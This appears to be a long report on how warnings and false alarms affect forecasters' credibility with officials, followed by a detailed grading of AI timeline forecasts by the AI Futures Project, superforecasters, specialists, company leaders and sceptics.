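Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of false alarms while holding everything else constant. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students managed road maintenance for a town. Each virtual night, they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer advised some students to salt when that chance was at least 10%, and 68% of those recommendations were false alarms. For other students the threshold was 20%, 30% or 40%, which reduced the share of false alarms to as little as 53%.

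Trust was only slightly lower when false alarms were more common, averaging 2.3 on a six-point scale at the highest rate and 2.8 at the lowest. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Adding the probability of frost to the advice helped more. With the threshold at 20%, it cut the average expected loss from $1,050 a night to $991. Following the advice every time would have cut the loss to $920.

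Explaining advice that had led to false alarms did not significantly raise trust or improve decisions in a related experiment with 164 students. Some read the arithmetic behind the advice, and others read why following it would lead to better results in the long run. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, which used a similar game, also found little evidence that an explanation could replace a stated probability. Flat recommendations became less persuasive after false alarms because they had sounded certain, and forecasts that combined a recommendation with a probability worked well.

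Stating a probability can discourage worthwhile precautions against an unlikely danger. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, where salting made sense at a 17% chance of frost, students who saw probabilities of 17 to 23% salted less often than students who saw only a forecast temperature. A forecaster who gives a low probability may keep the audience's trust but fail to persuade it to act.

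Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, studied the opposite error, in which an expert calls something unlikely and it happens. They told 291 people that a volcanologist thought it "unlikely" that lava would travel 3.5 km, or gave it a "20% likelihood", or both. The participants then learned that the lava had gone further. The expert lost credibility in every case, but lost the most after saying only "unlikely" and the least after saying only "20% likelihood". Putting the number in brackets after the word limited the loss significantly less than giving the number alone. In two further experiments, a range such as 10 to 30% limited the loss as well as a single figure did.

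The wording explained only about 8% of the variation in lost credibility, and it did not affect whether participants would evacuate the city the next time. The experiments were also hypothetical, so no participant suffered a real loss because of the expert. Within those limits, the results are most relevant to people who reassure others that a risk is low. If a serious accident happened, an AI company that had called it "unlikely" would probably lose more credibility than one that had put the chance at 20%, even if both meant the same thing.

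### Political experts who were wrong

Political experts are a closer comparison to AI forecasters, since they make long-range forecasts for an audience that includes officials. Over many years, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 of them. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The experts still did much better than untrained students, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

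Experts differed in accuracy mainly because of how they thought. Those who applied one big idea to everything, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than chance, while the foxes, who drew on many ideas and often said "however", did somewhat better. According to CXO Advisory's summary of the study, experts who did well on short-term forecasts also did well on long-term ones and outside their speciality. This gives officials some reason to consider a forecaster's short-term record when judging their longer-range claims, although Tetlock could only score events that people lived to see.

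The same summary reports that more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts who want media attention should not be diffident. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he agreed that people rarely remember the hedgehogs' wrong predictions, and said hedgehogs were overrepresented among those who had made the most far-sighted predictions. A forecaster can therefore earn a reputation from one famous success that their average accuracy does not justify. None of this shows that fame causes overconfidence, since television producers may prefer people who are already sure of themselves.

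Tetlock also recorded how experts defended their failed forecasts. Some said the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said the event had almost happened, or would still happen later. Some called the error the right mistake to make, because underestimating the danger would have been worse. Any of these defences can be true. But experts whose forecasts had come true seldom considered that they might have been lucky or almost wrong, which suggests the defences served to protect their beliefs.

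An official can test such a defence by asking whether the expert mentioned it before the outcome, or would have accepted it from a rival. For example, a forecaster can reasonably call a false alarm "the right mistake" only if they admitted beforehand that they were unsure.

### How officials respond to evidence and warnings

Very few of these studies tested officials. One that did was *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, for which the economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville ran experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. They asked officials and other development professionals how well they expected an aid programme to work, showed them research results, and asked again. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and took too little account of how precise the results were. Officials with the same habits would respond too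 strongly to reassuring forecasts and distinguish too little between well-founded and shaky estimates. However, the experiments tested beliefs about whether programmes work, and people may respond differently to news about danger.

Officials also respond to who is speaking. *Warning about War* (2019), by the political scientists Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, examines why officials believed some warnings of armed conflict and ignored others. They argue that much depends on the relationship between the source and the recipient, the political context and the conflict itself, and they reject the usual explanation that governments simply lack the will to listen. A good record may therefore help an outsider less than a long acquaintance with the minister would. Such case studies are vulnerable to hindsight, because a warning looks much clearer to anyone who already knows that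 the war happened.

Governments often don't check forecasters' records. Gardner and Tetlock observe that companies and governments spend enormous sums on forecasts but very little on checking their accuracy. They tell how the economist Kenneth Arrow, as a young statistician in the Second World War, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes". An official who wants a forecast to justify a plan has no reason to punish the forecaster for being wrong.

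### When experts say there is no danger

Officials and the public may judge a failed reassurance more harshly than a false alarm. In 1976, authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the La Soufrière volcano for months, but the major eruption they feared did not happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that people later judged the evacuation justified, while failures to warn before other eruptions drew lasting criticism. One of those eruptions was at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia in 1985, which killed about 23,000 people.

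The volcanologist Haroun Tazieff insisted in 1976 that the evacuation was unnecessary. He was right that no major eruption was coming, but his institute in Paris removed him as its head of volcanology that year. In Italy, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012 for reassuring residents of L'Aquila before an earthquake that killed more than 300 people. An appeal court acquitted the scientists two years later. According to press reports, the head of French military intelligence lost his post in 2022 after France failed to predict the invasion of Ukraine.

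These are famous cases, and false alarms that quietly ended a career would be harder to find. But the cases suggest that an official adviser who is unsure has a personal reason to warn. Someone outside government who says that AI is safe doesn't have the same reason, because they have no post to lose and no duty to the people who relied on them.

### Iraq, influenza and the year 2000

Four well-known warnings led to very different consequences for the people who gave them.

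| Warning | Outcome | What happened to those who warned | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | Investigators found no stockpiles | The director of central intelligence resigned in 2004 and received a presidential medal that year | A new office to lead US intelligence, and written standards for analysis |
| Swine influenza, 1976 | No pandemic | The head of the US Centers for Disease Control lost his job | In 2009 the US government treated making a vaccine and using it as separate decisions |
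| Swine influenza, 2009 | A pandemic milder than many had feared | The head of the World Health Organization won a second term | A new system of pandemic phases, and more openness about advisers |
| Year-2000 computer failures | Few serious failures | The US official in charge went on to other senior posts | Very little, because most of the new rules came before the date |

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them said it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission later found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Few individuals suffered professionally for these errors. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, cited family reasons when he resigned. In 2005 *The Washington Post* reported that two Army analysts, who had wrongly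 concluded that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for a nuclear programme, had received performance awards in each of the previous three years.

The reforms were meant to prevent the same errors by changing how analysts worked. A 2007 directive required analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. A 2015 revision assigned probability ranges to words, so that "likely" now means 55 to 80%. These rules apply to all analysts, whatever their reputation. A supervisor can check whether a report follows them as soon as it is written, but following them doesn't ensure that its conclusions are true.

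The agencies' collective reputation suffered for much longer. In August 2013 the British government asked Parliament to support military action after a chemical attack in Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, said that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and lost the vote by 285 to 272. When US officials correctly warned in early 2022 that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, journalists brought up Iraq again. Most of the people who had to overcome this distrust had not written the 2002 assessment. By contrast, the State Department's small intelligence bureau won praise for disputing the nuclear claim in 2002, a judgment officials could compare with those of rival agencies on the same question.

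One official soon lost his job over the 1976 influenza warning. After a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, David Sencer, who led the Centers for Disease Control, wrote a memo recommending vaccination of the whole country. It warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza but gave no probability. More than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped the programme in December, because about one extra person in every 100,000 vaccinated had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer early in 1977.

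It is hard to tell whether Sencer lost the job because of the false alarm, the harm done by the vaccine or the change of administration. The health secretary also commissioned a study by Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). One of their main criticisms was that officials had bundled several decisions into one. They could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for evidence that the virus was spreading. This would have reduced the harm from a false alarm without requiring better forecasts.

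The World Health Organization declared an influenza pandemic in June 2009 because a new virus was spreading widely. Its criteria did not require the disease to be severe. Critics accused the organisation of exaggerating the danger to benefit drug companies. In 2011, a review committee chaired by Fineberg found no evidence of this, but criticised the organisation for keeping its advisers' names secret during the emergency, which had made it harder for outsiders to tell an honest misjudgement from a self-interested one.

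In France, the person who suffered most was the health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, who had acted on the warning by ordering 94 million doses of vaccine. Only about six million people took it. Bachelot endured years of ridicule, until the shortage of masks in 2020 led many commentators to say that she had been right to prepare. Officials who see this happen to a colleague may be reluctant to heed the next warning, even from a forecaster whose reputation is intact.

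### When prevention succeeds

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so programmers feared that the software would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies worldwide spent, by most estimates, several hundred billion dollars on repairs and replacements. When very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

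A quiet New Year was weak evidence for that conclusion, because officials learn less about who was right from a good outcome when everyone expected the precautions to be effective. Suppose one forecaster had given a 50% chance of serious failures if nobody repaired anything, and a sceptic had given 5%. Without repairs, a quiet New Year would have raised an official's trust in the sceptic from 50% to 66%. If both agreed that repairs would remove nine-tenths of the risk, the forecaster would have given a quiet New Year a 95% chance and the sceptic 99.5%, so the official's trust in the sceptic should have risen only to 51%.

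The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the Y2K spending had been unnecessary, since countries and small businesses that did little had few problems. This is the best evidence against the warnings, but the comparison is imperfect because those who started late could use repairs that software companies had already made, and many depended less on computers.

Some systems did fail. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women because of the date error, and nobody noticed for months. The error could therefore do serious harm, but one case doesn't show whether the repairs were worth the money.

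The Y2K warnings had mixed effects on reputations. Peter de Jager, a consultant who had publicised the problem in a 1993 article called *Doomsday 2000*, faced accusations of hype, although by 1999 he was saying that the worst danger had passed. He could point only to a disaster that had not happened. John Koskinen, who led the US government's preparations and could point to a completed task, later ran the federal tax agency.

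A similar argument followed a storm in New Zealand in June 2026. Wellington evacuated hundreds of people because of forecast swells, but the damage was limited, and some commentators called the evacuation an overreaction. *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Eaves, Dyer and Renwick, 2026) notes that careful emergency management can look exactly like overreaction, whether the precautions worked or the hazard was weaker than forecast. It recommends public reviews after each event, as California requires, to explain why officials acted. It also describes a mayor who refused to declare an emergency before an earlier cyclone and suggested that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Once warnings become a political issue, forecasters can lose standing with part of the public even if they made no error.

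### Small expert audiences and events without precedent

Some findings about residents who hear tornado sirens apply better than others to advisers and legislators who hear warnings about AI. Expertise alone does not keep people from losing trust after false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews studies of people who monitor alarm systems, and reports that frequent false alarms can reduce their trust and slow their responses. But these operators may hear many alarms and soon learn which were false, while a senator may hear a few warnings about AI each year and wait years to learn whether they were right. The rates at which operators or tornado-zone residents lose trust therefore don't indicate how fast a senator will.

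Fatigue like that seen in Ukraine could affect officials sooner, since it did not depend on the alerts being wrong. If it does, forecasters could lose officials' attention before the first deadline in their forecasts has passed. A fall in invitations to testify would then be poor evidence that officials had judged the forecasts inaccurate.

The case for using numbers rather than words probably also applies to AI forecasts, because vague words leave both experts and laypeople guessing what a forecaster meant. But numbers may not protect an AI forecaster's reputation as well as they protected the volcanologist's. The volcanologist's 20% came from the volcano's history. There is no comparable history for a loss of control over AI, so a well-informed official may see an AI forecaster's figure as false precision. Participants in Jenkins and colleagues' experiments did not penalise precise figures,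 but probably few of them knew how volcanologists arrive at them.

Officials may also tolerate more false alarms about rare dangers than the costs justify. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, by Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, reports a laboratory experiment in which false alarms were made more costly. When the bad event was unlikely, people lowered what they would pay for a warning by less than the added cost warranted. If officials behave similarly, a forecaster who warns of an improbable catastrophe could keep their credibility for longer than they should. However, the participants knew how likely the event was, and officials do not.

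Tetlock's catalogue of excuses applies most directly to AI forecasting, since it depends on how experts protect their own beliefs and hardly at all on their audience. A forecaster whose date for powerful AI has passed can say the date was only a little early, and a sceptic can say a new system does not really count as intelligent. Both defences are much harder to reject when no earlier event shows what it would look like for the forecast to come true.

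Officials can change the rules most easily for sources they control. The US government could impose standards on its intelligence analysts because it employs them, and the Weather Service could tell its forecasters to raise their threshold. Officials have the same power over a government testing institute. They can't order an independent nonprofit, a blogger or a sceptical professor to show their sources and attach numbers to their words, but a committee can refuse to give weight to testimony that lacks both.

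## How accurate have forecasts about AI been so far?

The AI Futures Project has the fullest record of any AI forecaster, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish forecast dates, revise them every few months and grade themselves in public. They moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. They can look careful or unreliable, depending largely on which of their several dates one compares.

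### A scenario set in 2027 and the dates behind it

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in April 2025, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. This was faster than most of the team expected. A forecaster's *median* is the date by which they give an event a 50% chance of having happened. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but his median was 2028, and other members of the team had medians as late as the early 2030s. They kept 2027 in the scenario partly because changing it would have been annoying. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped to write the scenario, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

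The project has also changed which event it forecasts. In 2025 its main milestone was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The milestone is now an *automated coder*, an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher must also choose experiments and learn from them. The project uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental work. The table shows the central dates forecast by Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland.

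| When they gave the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

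Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for dangerous AI by years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in these reports, chiefly that they compared his old mode with a new median. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. The project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently, and readers could reasonably take the year in the title *AI 2027* for a forecast.

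The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down a five-year delay in the forecast date for a superhuman coder, using Lifland's assumptions. Most of the delay came from faults in the project's earlier model, and little from slow progress in AI. About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it could fully automate coding. The earlier model had overlooked diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Lower projections for computing power and staff added a year, and counting the computing power used by experiments added another. The last year came from other revised estimates, including 0.6 years for slower progress on tests than the project had expected. Officials who read *AI 2027* in 2025 were therefore reading the results of a faulty model, although the project found and published the faults itself.

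The forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) relied mainly on METR's measurements of AI's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They now thought it was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him. On a steady exponential trend, that change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months, so roughly a third of his revision may have come from his impression of the model.

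The August dates came with wide ranges. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the range of dates in which each author thought there was an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which is so wide that hardly anything that happens in the next few decades could count against it.

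Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic surprised the project, which estimated from it that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that even their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

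If METR is right, the forecasters whom critics call alarmists expected too small a speed-up. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3. If the true figure is near that, the old model was not far wrong and the new dates are too early.

An honest forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict, because any predictable change should already be reflected in the forecast. Kokotajlo's central date moved earlier four times between 2018 and 2022 (from about 2070 to 2027), later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, and earlier three times after that. The revisions therefore changed direction twice out of a possible ten times. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes of direction would occur only about 5% of the time. He may adjust too slowly, as Prendergast and Stole's model predicts for forecasters who want to seem able.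 But the pattern is only suggestive, because a median also tends to move later as time passes without the event, and some of these dates come from offhand remarks.

### Two-thirds of the predicted pace

The AI Futures Project has also graded the scenario itself. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 numerical predictions with actual progress and estimated in February 2026 that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario covers the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of its pace, the same events would take 51 months and finish in mid-2029. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75%, which would bring the finish forward to December 2028. The August update put it at 70 to 90%.

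Individual results varied widely around the 65% figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted that the best score on a test of software repairs would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace their model implied but 66% of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer measure because readers in 2025 could see only the published graph.

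The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 to 84%, while averaging within each category before combining the categories gives 58 to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the second method, despite its lower grade, because they thought computing power matters less than what AI can do with it.

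The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the most important prediction, how much AI speeds up AI research, had scored only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the speed-up had grown roughly as they expected, and that the score was low because they had since lowered their estimate of its April 2025 level. Second Thoughts accepted the explanation and corrected the article. Kokotajlo and Lifland's defence is reasonable, but it means they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they published the scenario.

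Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace looks like a failure only if the scenario is treated as a forecast. In April 2025, the median estimate of Lifland, one of its main authors, was that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, around five years away, whereas the scenario allowed less than two. Progress at well under half the scenario's pace would have matched that estimate. On the evidence to August 2026, progress has been slower than in the scenario but faster than Lifland expected.

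Five forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the scenario authors' models before publication and predicted a superhuman coder in 2032, later than the authors did, because they expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. During 2025 the authors moved their date later, towards FutureSearch's, then earlier again in early 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moves the company's date only one year earlier, to 2031. Nobody can settle the dispute until a superhuman coder exists, but the evidence since then has favoured the earlier dates.

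The same update describes parallels between the scenario and real events that the writer found unnerving. One can fairly be counted as a correct forecast. In the scenario, training AI to code also made it a good hacker, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had developed such abilities as a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning. Another parallel is much looser. In the scenario, companies sidelined individual employees who sympathised with AI safety, while in reality the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision that a judge then blocked. A reader looking for matches in a long story will find many, as the writer partly admits.

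### Forecasts for a single year

Short-term forecasts show accuracy more clearly, because many people answered the same questions before anyone knew the results. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were fairly junior and had some experience of AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

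| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Hacking contests | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
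| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

A group probably more excited about AI than almost anyone else still underestimated AI revenue by half. It also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. Kokotajlo made a similar mistake in an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), and has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. These forecasters seem to have understood the technology better than other people's reactions to it.

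They were also fairly well calibrated. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did, but only 58% did for revenue.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, set herself a similar test in January 2026, naming five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She graded them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had managed about three of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad. Of the harder ones, it had arguably managed one, research worthy of a top mathematics or computer science journal, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50% faster than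 she had predicted. But her probabilities may turn out to be about right, since they imply that AI will manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year.

### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters, who had the best records on other subjects, made the largest errors about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By 2025, the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI then achieved.

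| What AI achieved | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on reading long texts (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 that the specialists understood AI better. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so together they may provide little more evidence than a single question, which would put the odds at perhaps 3 to 1.

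Specialists were also too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists may expect a lot of progress in their own field, which happened to make the AI specialists' forecasts more accurate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasts were more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

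Three and a half years later, better-informed groups made the same kind of mistake. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure at the time was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 3.4 hours for the experts and 3.5 hours for the superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos.

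The experts' answer implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months. A few weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had said publicly that he thought it was doubling every four months. That rate implied a time horizon of more than six hours by December, which was closer to the actual result than the experts' forecast.

The same experts gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. Their definition differs from the AI Futures Project's, since it requires that most of the panel agree AGI exists and that running it not cost much more than human labour, but the gap between the forecasts is far too large for this difference to explain. It will be years before anyone can say that 2050 was wrong, but these experts' long-range forecasts deserve less deference because they have repeatedly underestimated AI progress even a few months ahead.

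A question from the 2022 tournament, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will provide an earlier test. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and AI specialists at 9%. As Hadshar notes, only five specialists answered the question, and forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Company leaders and a famous essay

Two attempts in 2026 to grade forecasts about AI reached nearly opposite conclusions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 of the most prominent public predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Of those five, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 was right. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.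 But in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public did worst. Company leaders were almost the only people who had overestimated progress, and Todd thinks they did so only slightly.

The two disagree less than they seem to, because the Ledger mainly collects bold claims by prominent people, many of whom run AI companies. It also gives no credit for near misses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The Ledger counts this as a miss, but in September 2026 Kokotajlo told senators that AI wrote almost all the code at leading companies.

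However, Todd is too generous to the executives. He says that what they expected within six months took six to 18. Eighteen months is three times as long as six, and if that ratio held for longer forecasts, something promised in five years could take 15. Anthropic's own forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 can soon be checked. Ryan Greenblatt gave it about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He later reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that several new models in a row had beaten his expectations, so his 6% may also have been a little too low when he gave it.

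Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) was an earlier and equally influential attempt to persuade governments that AGI was close. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. After a year, Nathan Delisle checked the essay's projections for computing power and algorithms and found them roughly right. After two years, a public scorecard rated eight of the essay's main predictions: three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. Investment had grown faster than Aschenbrenner expected, but revenue was well behind. He had sketched a rate of about $100 billion a year, while the highest estimate in Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation was about $60 billion.

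The essay's one failed prediction was that openly available models would fade and secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead. By mid-2026, open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. The prediction holds on a narrow reading, because the very best models are still proprietary. But about a third of the essay's policy proposals concerned protecting those secrets, so this error matters more to a government than the three successful predictions. Officials can't learn from an average score whether the advice depended on the prediction that was wrong.

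### Scoring the sceptics

Sceptics are harder to grade, since many give neither dates nor probabilities. They made their most confident claims in the second half of 2025, when, according to Wiblin (2026), opinion swung from very short timelines to longer ones than before. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, the White House adviser David Sacks declared that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong.

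Sacks had a good point that no company had pulled away from the others, and the AI Futures Project agreed in its own grading. *AI 2027* had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real gap among the top American companies was two months or less. But the broader claim that rapid progress had been disproved was premature, because four months of data could not refute forecasts for 2027 or 2028. It looks weaker now that progress on coding has sped up. Kokotajlo made a milder version of the same mistake in December 2025, when he still thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

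Sceptics had evidence at the time from a randomised trial by METR, in which experienced programmers took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a follow-up in February 2026, METR estimated that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. By April, Anthropic's staff were reporting a typical fourfold speed-up, which is probably too high. The original finding was sound and had helped to show that the AI Futures Project was overestimating AI's usefulness in early 2025, but it was a poor guide to how useful AI would be in 2026.

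In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company revisits his claim from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks the claim was probably true then, but that the machines are now close. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Sceptics who are right about what AI cannot do today can still mislead officials who assume the limit will last.

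Sceptics who put numbers on their doubts could lose trust quickly. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and it did reach it. If a rival had said 50%, someone who had trusted both equally would then have had reason to favour the rival by about 22 to 1.

The sceptics' best argument concerns practical usefulness. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long ones predict. AI's failure to plan weddings or supply a workforce of agents in 2025 supports this, while the revenue figures are strong evidence against it. Second Thoughts replies that revenue is extraordinary for such a young technology but still lower than the test scores would lead one to expect.

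### Who wrote the questions and who marked them

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose what to measure, estimated some of the results themselves and decided how to average them. Their choices look fair, and they published the spreadsheet. But officials should give more weight to the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, because its organisers fixed the questions in advance and had no forecast of their own to defend.

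Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas. OpenAI sets these levels itself, so it could decide whether the forecasters were right. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for those answers is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50% each time. Nobody could score the fourth area, persuasion, because OpenAI dropped the category.

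The detailed rules of a forecasting question can matter as much as who judges it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, both groups put the chance at about 20% by 2030. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because the body that awards the prize waits at least two years after publication, so a proof published in 2026 cannot count until 2028. A low forecast for 2027 may therefore reflect doubt about AI's ability or just knowledge of the rules, and readers cannot tell which from the score.

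Question-writers also make mistakes. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader called titotal found an error in how the panel had framed one of its questions, and the institute revised its report. Cotra points out that tasks that are easy to specify are also disproportionately easy for AI. Clearly worded milestones therefore tend to make progress look faster than it is in ordinary work.

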